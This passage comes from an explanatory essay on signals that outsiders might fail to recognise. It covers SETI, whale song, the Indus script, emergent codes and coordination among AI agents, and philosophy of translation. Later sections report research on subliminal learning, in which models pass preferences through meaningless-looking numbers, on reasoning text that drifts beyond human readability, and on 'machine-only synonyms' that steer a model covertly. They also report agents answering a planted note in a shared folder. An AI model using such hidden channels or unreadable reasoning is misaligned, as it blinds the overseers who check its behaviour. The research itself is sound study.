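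Which signals a search can find depends on what astronomers measure. In *A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive*, Painter, Croft and colleagues (2024) divided recordings of 2,623 stars into narrow blocks of frequencies. They calculated the *kurtosis* of each block, which is high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. The kind of noise they expected has a kurtosis close to zero on their scale. They looked for blocks with high kurtosis when the telescope pointed at the star and low kurtosis when it pointed elsewhere, which would suggest that the signal came from the star rather than from a transmitter on Earth.

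The method can detect a signal without assuming its form, but only if the signal differs from noise. A noise-like transmission that filled a whole block evenly would raise the power without changing the kurtosis, so the search would miss it.

Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, measured total power instead, so the form of the signal did not matter. The search covered stars within 100 parsecs (about 326 light-years). Croft found 51 radio sources whose positions closely matched that of a star. All but one matched stars of types that naturally emit radio waves, and the remaining source turned out not to be at its star's position.

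Stars also produce radio waves, so a detection based on measuring power is not enough to show technology. The search was also far too insensitive to find a civilisation like ours. For a typical star, it could rule out steady emission above about 4 × 10⁸ watts per hertz. Garrett puts the Earth's leakage in one commonly used radio band at about 400 watts per hertz, a million times less. He estimates that a civilisation using about a thousand times as much power as humanity would leak 4 × 10⁵ watts per hertz, which is still a thousand times too faint for Croft's search. He calculates that future telescopes could detect this leakage from up to 100 parsecs away if they observed the same patch of sky for about 1,000 hours.

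A sender that wanted to be found could choose a noise-like signal. In *Interstellar Communication*, Messerschmitt (2011) distinguishes discovering a signal from extracting its information, and argues that a wideband, noise-like signal helps with discovery because local radio interference is unlikely to resemble it. The receiver has to guess the exact pattern, but Messerschmitt thinks this is feasible if the sender uses something both sides are likely to know, such as the binary digits of π. The receiver compares the incoming signal with the guessed pattern and adds up the agreement over many digits. If the guess is right, the total grows while random noise largely cancels out.

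Other designs rely less on guesswork. *A new class of SETI beacons that contain information* (2012) describes a signal that carries a message and takes at most twice the computing power of a narrowband search to find. However, Bennett's senders are not trying to contact us, so they have no reason to adopt either design.

### From good generalisation to compression

In 2021 Bennett also extended the argument from an intelligence's messages to its reasoning. He wrote that the ability to generalise is closely related to compression, and gave the example of two points, which infinitely many curves can join but only one straight line can. He argued that a superintelligent AGI would find the most general solution to its task, which would probably be among the most compressed. He concluded that people might be unable to interpret the reasons for its decisions, just as they cannot read a compressed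 signal.

There is good evidence that compression and generalisation often go together. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) presents a mathematical guarantee that a model's expected error on new data is at most its error on the training data plus a term that shrinks as the model becomes more compressible. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) derived a measure of how many bits it takes to describe a trained neural network. In tests on two standard image datasets, the measure had correlations above 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new images. They note that researchers still debate whether the preference for simple explanations holds for networks large enough to memorise all their training data.

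Bennett soon changed his mind about why the two go together. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) questioned choosing the shortest hypothesis and proposed choosing the weakest, the one that rules out least. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) cites proofs from that work that choosing the simplest hypothesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning from as few examples as possible.

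Bennett now distinguishes the form of a rule from its function. A rule's length depends on the language it is written in, but how much it rules out depends on its function. For example, "Freeze!" is one word and forbids almost everything, while "Do whatever you like" is longer and forbids nothing. Bennett shows that if a vocabulary had a separate term for every possible fact, every rule could be one term long, and length would be unrelated to generalisation.

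Real vocabularies are finite, so they cannot have a short term for everything. Bennett argues that evolution and engineers both favour vocabularies in which versatile rules are short. This would explain why simple rules tend to generalise well without simplicity being the cause. He compares this to injured people who travel by ambulance, who are more likely to die than other people because of their injuries, not the ambulance.

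The revision casts doubt on Bennett's 2021 argument but does not refute it. If weakness matters rather than compression, the best solution need not be the most compressed, so compression need not make a superintelligence hard to interpret. But if weak rules usually take short forms in practice, its solution might still be highly compressed. Bennett's proof also assumes that every possible task is equally likely. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites evidence that real-world data tends to have simple patterns, and where that is true, a preference for simplicity is useful in its own right. Bennett's 2025 account of unrecognised intelligences relies on scale and incentive, not on compression.

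The revision does not address a problem with the 2021 argument, which is that a compressed message is different from a compressed solution. In the café example, the table of codewords contains what the café has learned about its customers, and the digits carry only the information that the table does not supply. The digits look random, but the table is four lines long and easy to understand. Similarly, Bennett's straight line is easier to understand than any of the curves he contrasts it with.

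A solution written in the fewest possible digits might still be hard to read. The shortest program for anything must look random, because otherwise someone could shorten it. But an observer could run the program, watch what it does and describe it at greater length. Whether people could then understand an AGI's reasons would depend on how familiar its concepts were, which takes us back to Bennett's argument about tasks. Capable agents also need not compress their messages, and artificial agents that develop their own codes do not always make them short.

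### Looking for language in the statistics

Many signals are not well compressed, and Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan suggest searching these for statistical features that human languages share. One is *Zipf's law*, by which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. The law holds approximately in almost all human texts.

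To apply Zipf's law to an unknown signal, researchers first have to decide what counts as a word. In 2025 Inbal Arnon, Simon Kirby, Ellen Garland and colleagues published a solution for humpback whale song. Human infants seem to find words in speech partly by noticing which sounds predict one another. An infant who hears English often hears "ty" after "pre", but almost anything can follow "pretty", so the word probably ends there. Arnon and colleagues used the same idea to divide eight years of recorded whale song, cutting wherever the next sound became hard to predict. The frequencies of the resulting pieces followed Zipf's law closely.

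The researchers did not conclude that the pieces have meanings, as words do. Humpbacks learn their songs from one another, and Arnon and colleagues think that having a few very common pieces and many rare ones may make anything passed on this way easier to learn. If so, Zipf's law may help identify behaviour that animals learn from each other, whether or not that behaviour has meaning. The law can also arise without learning. In 1957 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random, including the space bar, would produce "words" whose frequencies roughly follow it.

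A message can also fail the test. The café's short code contains no spaces, and an eavesdropper who split it wherever the next digit became hard to predict would have to split it at every digit. Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan write that Zipf's law can still hold after compression, but they don't demonstrate this, and it could not hold after compression this thorough.

A dispute about the Indus script shows that such tests are hard to interpret even when people made the signs. The Indus civilisation, which flourished more than 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and north-western India, left thousands of inscriptions that nobody has deciphered. Most are on seals, and they have about five signs each. In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the inscriptions are not writing but some other kind of symbol, perhaps religious or political.

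In 2009 Rajesh Rao and colleagues responded by measuring the *conditional entropy* of the Indus signs, which is how uncertain the next sign is once the current one is known. In English, for example, the next letter is much easier to predict after a "q" than after an "a". Conditional entropy is high when signs follow one another at random and low when their order is rigid. Rao's team found that the Indus signs fell between these extremes, close to languages such as English, Sumerian and Old Tamil and well away from DNA, proteins and a computer programming language.

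Sproat objected that systems other than language can also be neither random nor rigid, and that DNA and computer code are poor substitutes for the symbols people might have put on seals. In 2014 he compared written languages with a larger collection of non-linguistic systems, including totem poles and weather forecast icons. Conditional entropy did not reliably separate the two groups. Two other measures, one of them based on how often signs repeat, separated them better, and both classified the Indus inscriptions as non-linguistic.

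Rao and colleagues replied that they had never presented conditional entropy as proof. They regard it as evidence that, together with other evidence such as the arrangement of the signs in lines, makes the linguistic hypothesis more likely. This use is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker if many non-linguistic systems give similar results, and Sproat's comparison suggests that many do. His own measures are also inconclusive, because an inscription of five signs leaves little room for repetition.

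The dispute is about signs that everyone can see and that people plainly made on purpose. A test of a radio signal could not take either fact for granted. Rao's test would also place the café's short code at the random extreme, further from language than the Indus signs, although every digit is part of a message.

### A message from Mars orbit

A receiver can sometimes recover a message's structure without knowing what the message is about. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a picture towards a star cluster as a string of 1,679 bits. Since 1,679 is the product of the primes 23 and 73, a receiver who tried to arrange the bits in a rectangle would have only two choices of shape other than a single line.

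In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023), Zenil, Adams and colleagues developed a more general way to recover the dimensions of a message from an unknown source, without assuming how the sender encoded it. They demonstrated it mainly on images. The method relies on the message not being random, so it has less structure to use when the sender compresses the message well.

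The artist Daniela de Paulis and her collaborators tried the whole process in a project called *A Sign in Space*. On 24 May 2023, a European Space Agency spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message they had written to simulate one from extraterrestrials. Three radio telescopes on Earth recorded it, and the project invited the public to work out what it said.

The project had announced when and from where the signal would come, so volunteers did not have to notice it themselves. They still had to separate the message from the technical data that a spacecraft normally sends. A large online community did this within about ten days and obtained a black image with clusters of white dots.

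Decoding it took another year. In June 2024 Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli, from the United States, found that the image was the starting point of a *cellular automaton*, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a simple rule. When they ran it, the dots moved to form diagrams of five amino acids, building blocks of proteins.

The Chaffins knew they had succeeded because they recognised the result. The diagrams are in a notation that human chemists use, and someone who did not know it might have let the automaton keep running and seen only more moving dots. Bennett's argument predicts this difficulty, since a receiver needs to share something with the sender to know when decoding is complete. Decoding still took a year, even though both sides were human, had a scientific education and wanted the message to be understood.

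Even then, nobody outside the project knew what the sender meant by the amino acids. They could be a description of the sender's biology, a question about ours, a greeting or a warning. When the European Space Agency announced the solution in October 2024, it left the interpretation open, and the project invited people to keep discussing it.

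## Do artificial agents use signals that others cannot read?

Artificial agents are easier to study than whales or extraterrestrials because researchers can set the agents' task, record every message and examine the internal workings of both parties. Most agents in these experiments are neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many internal numbers, called weights, to improve their scores.

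### Codes that networks invent

In a *referential game*, a sender signals to a receiver which of several things is the target. In 2017 Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni published a version for two neural networks, based on the signalling game that Skyrms adopted from Lewis. Both networks see the same two photographs, perhaps of a beaver and a bayonet, but only the sender is told which is the target. The sender picks one symbol from a fixed list. The receiver sees the photographs in random order, along with the symbol, and guesses the target. Both networks earn a point for a correct guess, and training makes the choices that earned it more likely.

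Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested whether pairs of networks that learn to communicate use symbols for kinds of object, such as one for beavers and another for bayonets. The networks had photographs of 463 kinds of object and a list of 100 symbols. Of 100 pairs trained from different random starting points, 96 learned to communicate.

By the end of training, how similar any two photographs were to the sender correlated almost perfectly with how similar they were to the receiver (0.98), but only weakly with how similar they were to the image-recognition software that supplied both networks' input (0.33). For example, a sender treated two photographs of avocados as very different, and photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly the same.

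Bouchacourt and Baroni also tested the agents on random noise instead of photographs. The best pair found the target 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a harder version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object, such as two pictures of a beaver. Only 19 of 100 pairs mastered this version, and the best of them was right 87% of the time on noise. When the researchers made the other noise image the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols therefore seem to express a comparison between two inputs, as "the lighter one" does, rather than name a kind of object.

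These symbols are signals, because training kept them for their effect on the receiver. They also illustrate Bennett's argument on a small scale. The networks only had to tell two inputs apart, which they could do without a concept of a beaver. An observer who assumed that the networks categorized the inputs as people do would mistranslate the symbols, and might not discover the mistake until someone ran the game with noise as the input.

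The codes that networks invent can also be much less efficient than human language. People tend to give common things short names, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) had one network name 1,000 different items to another in messages of up to 30 symbols. The most common item came up about 13% of the time, a thousand times as often as the rarest. In one setting the alphabet had 40 symbols, including one that marked the end of a message, so an efficient code would have needed at most three symbols for any item. The networks instead made most messages long and gave the most common items the longest ones.

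The listener seems to have caused the long messages. Even before training, listeners could tell long messages apart more easily than short ones, and speakers were not penalised for length. When the researchers added a penalty, common items got shorter messages. Bennett's argument about compressed messages therefore applies only to senders that have a reason to keep their messages short.

### Partners that trained apart

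The two networks in a referential game learn together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied how well agents play with partners they have not trained with. They used Hanabi, a co-operative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. The players try to lay down the cards of each colour in numerical order, for up to 25 points, and the game ends if they make three mistakes. A player can spend a turn on a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Regular partners often agree on an extra meaning for a hint, such as "play your newest card".

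Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by each of four methods and paired them up:

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard, with practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play, with the same practice | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained in the standard way scored almost perfectly with their own partners and about a tenth as much with others. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

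All these agents had the same rules, the same payoffs and similar networks, so having the same task is not enough for communication. This agrees with Bennett, who also requires similar solutions. Comparing these agents is a better-controlled test of that requirement than comparing species, because the agents differed in little except the solutions they had learned. However, they could not keep learning after training, so like the honeyguides in Mozambique that ignored the Hadza whistle, they had no chance to find out what a stranger's signals meant.

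Hu and colleagues explain the problem with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners who practise together settle on one of the nine, but strangers can't know which one to choose. They do better with the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out. *Other-play* trains agents to choose as strangers should. In Hanabi, the computer shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so that neither can rely on a private meaning for blue.

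Agents that unfamiliar partners can understand also scored higher with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading agent trained in the standard way.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) restricted how agents interpret one another's past moves, which nearly eliminated the gap between their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. At the method's simplest level, agents use no private conventions. In three-player Hanabi, these agents scored 20.52 with their own copies and 20.41 with agents from other training runs, while other-play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Giving up private conventions therefore lowered scores by about 3.5 points with familiar partners and raised them by about 3 with unfamiliar ones.

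In late 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues used a different method to get agents to co-ordinate with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), they asked large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write and test programs that would play well with partners the programs had not encountered before. Each model wrote several programs in separate sessions, with differently worded instructions and no access to its earlier work.

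In one layout of a co-operative cooking game, standard agents had previously averaged 172 points with their training partners and 36 with agents they had not trained with. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 with their own copies and 196 with programs from other sessions. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

In two-player Hanabi, agents that understand each other very well can still fail to understand a partner that uses different conventions, though a plain explanation is sometimes enough to fix this. Off-Belief Learning agents averaged 23.76 with agents from other training runs but only 5.19 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with the same bot. When Chirra and colleagues gave Claude a written description of the conventions, its programs scored 20.25, close to the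 21.05 that the bot scores with its own copies.

The models had all learned from human writing, which may have given them a common idea of what a sensible partner would do, as Chirra and colleagues acknowledge. This would fit Bennett's condition that the parties have similar experiences. The models had not simply memorised the answers, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the cooking game's six standard layouts but wrote programs that beat every earlier method on them. The goal they were given also made a difference. When the researchers asked for programs that did as well as possible with their own copies, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with copies but had a larger gap in performance between copies and strangers.

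Other 2026 results are less encouraging. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models that chose their own moves co-ordinated well in a simple hint game, but the programs they wrote did not, and the models also scored poorly on a small version of Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues used recent models that could revise their programs after testing them, and found that weaker models did worse and revision seemed essential. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), which had models play Hanabi directly, mixed teams of a stronger and a weaker model scored between what each model scored with copies of itself. This is preliminary evidence that language models do not fail with strangers as badly as the agents of 2020 did.

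### A message board for copies of one model

In all these games, the agents shared a goal and had to co-operate to score. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models communicate when nobody asks them to. Some models had done so in July 2026, when they set up a message board during an OpenAI evaluation.

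Five copies of one model ran at a time. Each copy was given eight hidden mathematical functions, each of which turned six numbers into one. It could try a limited number of inputs and see the results, and then had to write a program that predicted the outputs for new inputs. Perfect predictions scored 1, and always answering zero scored about 0.5. Each copy was told to maximise its own score.

In the main comparison, all five copies had the same eight functions, although nobody told them so. Each copy could make eight queries per function, so by pooling their results they could have had up to 40 observations of each. Each of 13 models did ten runs with a message board and ten without. The instructions mentioned the board but not other agents, and did not include a request to post.

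| Model | Score without the board | Messages per run | Change in score with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.023 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.019 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |
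| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.006 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 0.443 to 0.577 | 0 | −0.021 to +0.014 |

Models that did better alone tended to post more, but only three gained much from posting. Argon gained the most, although it posted less than Astra. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to "please HOLD your queries" until it had its first results, and the agents then divided the remaining queries. Astra agents with the same functions didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight queries, which was too late to plan together. Claude Fable 5.1 mostly solved the problems alone and then posted a summary.

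For five of the models, Eichhorn and colleagues also varied how many functions the copies shared (none, four or all eight) and how many queries they could make per function (4, 8, 16 or 32). Luna never posted. Terra, Sol, Astra and Fable posted more on average when their copies shared more functions. The effect was statistically clear for Astra. For Sol, it depended on the number of queries and was strongest at 8 and 16. For Terra and Fable, it could have been due to chance.

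Sol's messages suggest that overlap affected whether agents kept posting more than whether they started, because they could not know in advance whether the others' data would be relevant. With 16 queries per function, Sol agents posted about as often before first reading another agent's message whether they shared no functions (3.4 posts per run) or all eight (3.6). After reading one, they posted 7.7 times per run with no shared functions and 31.8 times with all eight.

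The effect of overlap on scores is less certain. At 8 and 16 queries, Sol and Astra gained most from the board when the copies shared every function, but the overall effect of overlap was statistically clear only for Astra. Eichhorn and colleagues also point out that the comparison is flawed because they measured every gain against copies that had worked alone on the fully shared functions. With less overlap, four of the five copies had some different functions, which may have been easier or harder to predict.

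The gains largely disappeared at 32 queries, probably because the agents could learn enough on their own. More surprisingly, Sol and Astra also gained little at four queries, when they needed help most. Their messages were often broad requests for advice, and they rarely realised that they had functions in common.

The posts are signals, but the study tests whether agents are willing to communicate and whether communicating helps them. It does not test comprehension, because all five copies shared one language and one set of weights. In a run with no shared functions, a Sol agent read a proposal to pool data, replied that the values did not match and never posted again. It evidently understood the proposal but had no use for it, much as Agent B in the fire example understood the flash. The result therefore supports Bennett's view that agents attend to what is relevant to their tasks, but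 not his view that they fail to understand the rest. Groups of different models would test comprehension better, but Eichhorn and colleagues did not run any.

A further experiment replaced the board with a note in a shared folder. The note, from a fictitious "Agent 006", asked the reader to share data through files. The instructions did not mention the folder but told agents to explore their workspace and read what they found. Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run with four or eight queries. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

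Of 150 Luna agents, 149 came across the note and none replied. Their silence does not show that they failed to understand it, because a receiver can notice, decode and interpret a signal and still decide not to act on it. Claude Fable 5.1 agents also rarely replied, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that the request was irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy, or that complying would conflict with their limit on queries.

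### Numbers that pass on a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one language model influences another through data that look meaningless to people, unlike the messages on Eichhorn's board, which people could read. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. Afterwards, the student often named the owl as its favourite animal.

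Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with politicians. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such preference.

They also trained a simple statistical test to recognise lists from a teacher that loved pandas. Given one of these lists and one from an ordinary teacher, the test ranked them correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The preference must affect the numbers somehow, because students pick it up. A student trains on 10,000 lists, so differences too small to detect in any one of them may add up.

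The effect depends on the student as well as the numbers. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found it reliable only when teacher and student started from the same weights. In van der Weijden's experiments, it was strong in the Qwen model and almost absent in the Ministral model, even though each student shared its teacher's starting weights. For some preferences, training had the opposite effect. Qwen named elephants less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favored them.

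In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect is fragile. Researchers can retrain a model by *full fine-tuning*, which may change all its weights, or by *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which needs less computing because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that preferences passed best through medium-sized add-ons and not at all through full fine-tuning.

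They also found that the preference often appeared only in the right context. One student had a teacher that preferred wolves, and the student's training examples all began with the standard line "You are Qwen". The student named wolves about 50% of the time when that line came before the question, and about 13% without it. When the researchers switched off the add-on only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared.

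Feng, Springer and colleagues corrected part of this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026). Nief and colleagues had used one training speed for add-ons of every size. When Feng and colleagues chose a suitable speed for each size, the smallest add-ons passed on the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly, so the effect does not require LoRA. Feng and colleagues suggest that when there are too many lists to memorise, adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to reproduce them. They questioned their students in the same standard context used in training, so their results do not affect the finding about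 context.

In the paper by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model's preference for owls shows up in the numbers it generates as a side effect, so the numbers are closer to a cue than to the "hidden signals" in the paper's title. They may not even be a cue under Smit's classification, because nothing had shaped the student model to respond to a teacher's preferences. Such numbers would become a signal if someone deliberately used them to influence a model.

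The result fits Bennett's expectation that similar agents can affect each other in ways that outsiders miss. A language model's starting weights are roughly the closest thing it has to a body. However, Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models, possibly because separately trained models come to represent some things alike. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's preferences, but the student does not interpret the numbers as a listener interprets a sentence, and it need not infer anything about the teacher.

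### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people sometimes find the text hard to follow. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. It also quotes a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that contains the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", which have no apparent connection to anything.

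Sullivan and Koller blame the drift from human language on a common form of training that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. The model's reasoning can then change in any way that does not make the answers worse. They prove that this training places no limit on how far the model's language can drift, whereas training it to imitate example texts does, because the model has to stay fairly close to those texts. In their experiments, the drift appeared when models had to learn something new, rather than just bring out an ability they already had.

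The strange text may be a useful shorthand, or it may be residue that remains because nothing in training selected against it. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study in which Arun Jose removed the unreadable parts of models' reasoning, and the models did considerably worse. As in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test, the drop suggests that at least some of the text is useful.

However, removing text also makes the reasoning shorter and unlike what the model would normally write, and either change could harm its answers. Jose also found that when a model answered the same questions repeatedly, its readable attempts were no better or worse than its unreadable ones. If the unreadable text were a shorthand that worked better than plain language, we would expect the attempts that used it to do better. The two results are compatible if a model uses whatever it has written so far but could have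 reached the same answer in plain language.

Sullivan and Koller argue that readability and performance conflict. The developers of the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero saw it switch between English and Chinese as it reasoned, and when they penalised this, its reasoning became more readable but its performance suffered. Sullivan and Koller also offer a proof that limiting drift always limits the reward that a model can reach. They measure drift with a formula of the same form as Skyrms's measure of information:

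drift = Σ P(text) × log₂ [ P(text) / Q(text) ], averaged over prompts

Here P is the probability that a person would write a given piece of reasoning and answer, and Q is the probability that the model would.

The proof does not show that a better model has to be harder to read, because its formula for drift counts answers as well as reasoning. Suppose that half of people answer a question correctly and half make the same mistake. A model that makes the mistake 1% of the time has a drift of at least 2.3 bits, and one that makes it 0.01% of the time has a drift of at least 5.6 bits. The drift grows without limit as the model becomes more reliable, even if it explains every answer in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but maintain that this still counts as a change in language.

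They also found that separate training runs drifted in different ways, even when they started from the same model and the same data. The Hanabi agents' private conventions also varied from one run to the next. One model might therefore be unable to check another's reasoning, even if both had learned the same tasks. But models can sometimes read text that people cannot. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers had models compress text until people could no longer understand it, and models could still use it with little loss.

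If the reasoning text helps, it is a kind of signal from the model to itself, because training favoured it for its effect on what the model wrote next. It is a cue to a person who reads it to check what the model is doing, because training did not shape it to inform that person. If the text is residue, it is not a signal, though it might still be a cue to how the model was trained.

### Words that mean something else to a model

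A model can interpret a text differently from a person, even when the person can read it easily. In 2025 John Hewitt and colleagues added invented words to a language model's vocabulary. They taught the model each word from examples of some behaviour, such as flattery, and left everything else in the model unchanged. They asked the model to explain what the new word meant, then tested whether using the explanation in place of the word produced the same behaviour.

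Some of the explanations contained what Hewitt and colleagues call *machine-only synonyms*. These are ordinary words that produce the behaviour in the model even though people see no connection between the two. It is as if asking for a "purple" answer reliably produced a short one.

A person who found such a word in someone's instructions to a model would give it its usual meaning or think it an odd choice, and would probably look no further. This could make the word easier to miss than gibberish, which looks as though it needs explaining.

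Nobody chose these words for their effect on the model, but the model may respond to one as if it were a signal even when the writer uses it innocently. A writer who knows about the effect can use the word to produce it, and that is a signal a bystander could miss even after reading the whole message. Hewitt and colleagues could discover the synonyms because the model also uses English, which let them ask it what a word meant and check its answer against what it did.

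## Could there be a language that outsiders could never recognise?

A language model that uses some words oddly still shares English with us. Bennett's argument allows for a more extreme case, in which another intelligence has a language so unlike ours that people could never recognise it as one. Some philosophers have doubted that this idea makes sense. Others accept that it does, but expect intelligent beings to have too much in common for such a language to exist.

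### Translating from nothing

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked how a linguist could translate the language of a people that no outsider had ever contacted. He called this *radical translation*. In his example, a rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the locals agree.

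Quine argued that this kind of evidence can't settle what the word refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and anyone who points at one of these points at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but only after deciding which local word means "same", and that decision is open to similar doubt. So several translations can fit everything the speakers do.

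Quine's linguist has too many possible translations, whereas Bennett worries that we might have none. The linguist also has advantages that someone eavesdropping on an unknown intelligence would lack. The linguist assumes that the sounds are speech, can work out how the locals say yes and no, and can see the rabbit they are probably talking about.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, built on Quine's work to argue against the idea that groups might have concepts so different that nobody could translate between them. He first considered total failure, in which we could not translate any significant range of a language's sentences.

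Suppose we observe some activity and can't interpret any of it. We might call it a language we can't translate, but any evidence that we can't interpret it is also evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson thought this conclusion was true, but he found the argument too quick because it comes close to defining a language as something we can translate, so he looked for further support.

He pointed out that speaking involves beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright claims to believe it, and it is hard to see how we could attribute such a specific belief to anyone without translating their words. He admitted that this is not a proof.

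Davidson also considered a chain of translations, in which we could translate Saturnian into English and the Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

His argument can be taken further. If a Saturnian passed on Plutonian weather forecasts in words we understood, and the forecasts came true, we would have good reason to think that Plutonian was a language. But we would then have a translation of it through Saturnian. If the Saturnian added that the rest of what the Plutonians said could not be put into English, translation would have failed only in part.

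Davidson's last step was to consider whether language could be defined without mentioning translation, as anything that organises experience or anything that fits it. On the first definition, he argued that only separate things can be organised, such as losing a button or hearing an oboe, and that a language that picks out such things must be very like ours. On the second, he argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien set of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

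Davidson doubted that we understand what this means. The logician Alfred Tarski had required a theory of truth for a language to specify when each of its sentences is true. For German, one such statement is that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the German sentence into English. Davidson concluded that we have no understanding of what it is for a sentence to be true apart from our ability to translate it.

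Partial failures are easier to make sense of. Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. If a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch and says "Look at that handsome yawl", the friend probably uses "yawl" differently from us. We can work this out because we agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat. Davidson held that all interpretation depends on such agreement, so we must start by assuming that other speakers are right about most things. Philosophers call this the principle of *charity*.

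Charity resembles Bennett's claim that we understand others by assuming they are like us. Bennett held that this assumption can fail, while Davidson argued that no one can interpret speech without it. Both may be right, since the students whose online chats were secretly crossed with other people's needed charity to understand anything they read, but charity also led some of them to find sense in messages that were not meant for them.

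### What exists and what we could find out

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we can have reason to believe in facts we could never state or understand, such as what it is like to perceive the world by echolocation. Intelligent bats or Martians might decide that there was nothing in particular it was like to be human, and we know they would be wrong.

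Nagel answered Davidson directly in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined a world in which nobody ever developed mentally beyond the age of nine. These people could not understand the general theory of relativity, but it would still be true. If one of them suggested that some truths were beyond them all, and another replied that the suggestion made no sense, the first would be right. Nagel saw no reason to assume that our situation is different.

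So even if nobody could ever have evidence that a language was totally untranslatable, such a language might still exist. Davidson's argument against this depends on a link between truth and translation, which is open to question. Tarski requires a translation into the language in which the theory of truth is written, and that need not be our language. The Plutonians could write a theory of truth for Plutonian in Plutonian. A defender of Davidson could reply that *we* would still not know what we meant by calling their sentences true. Philosophers have not settled this dispute.

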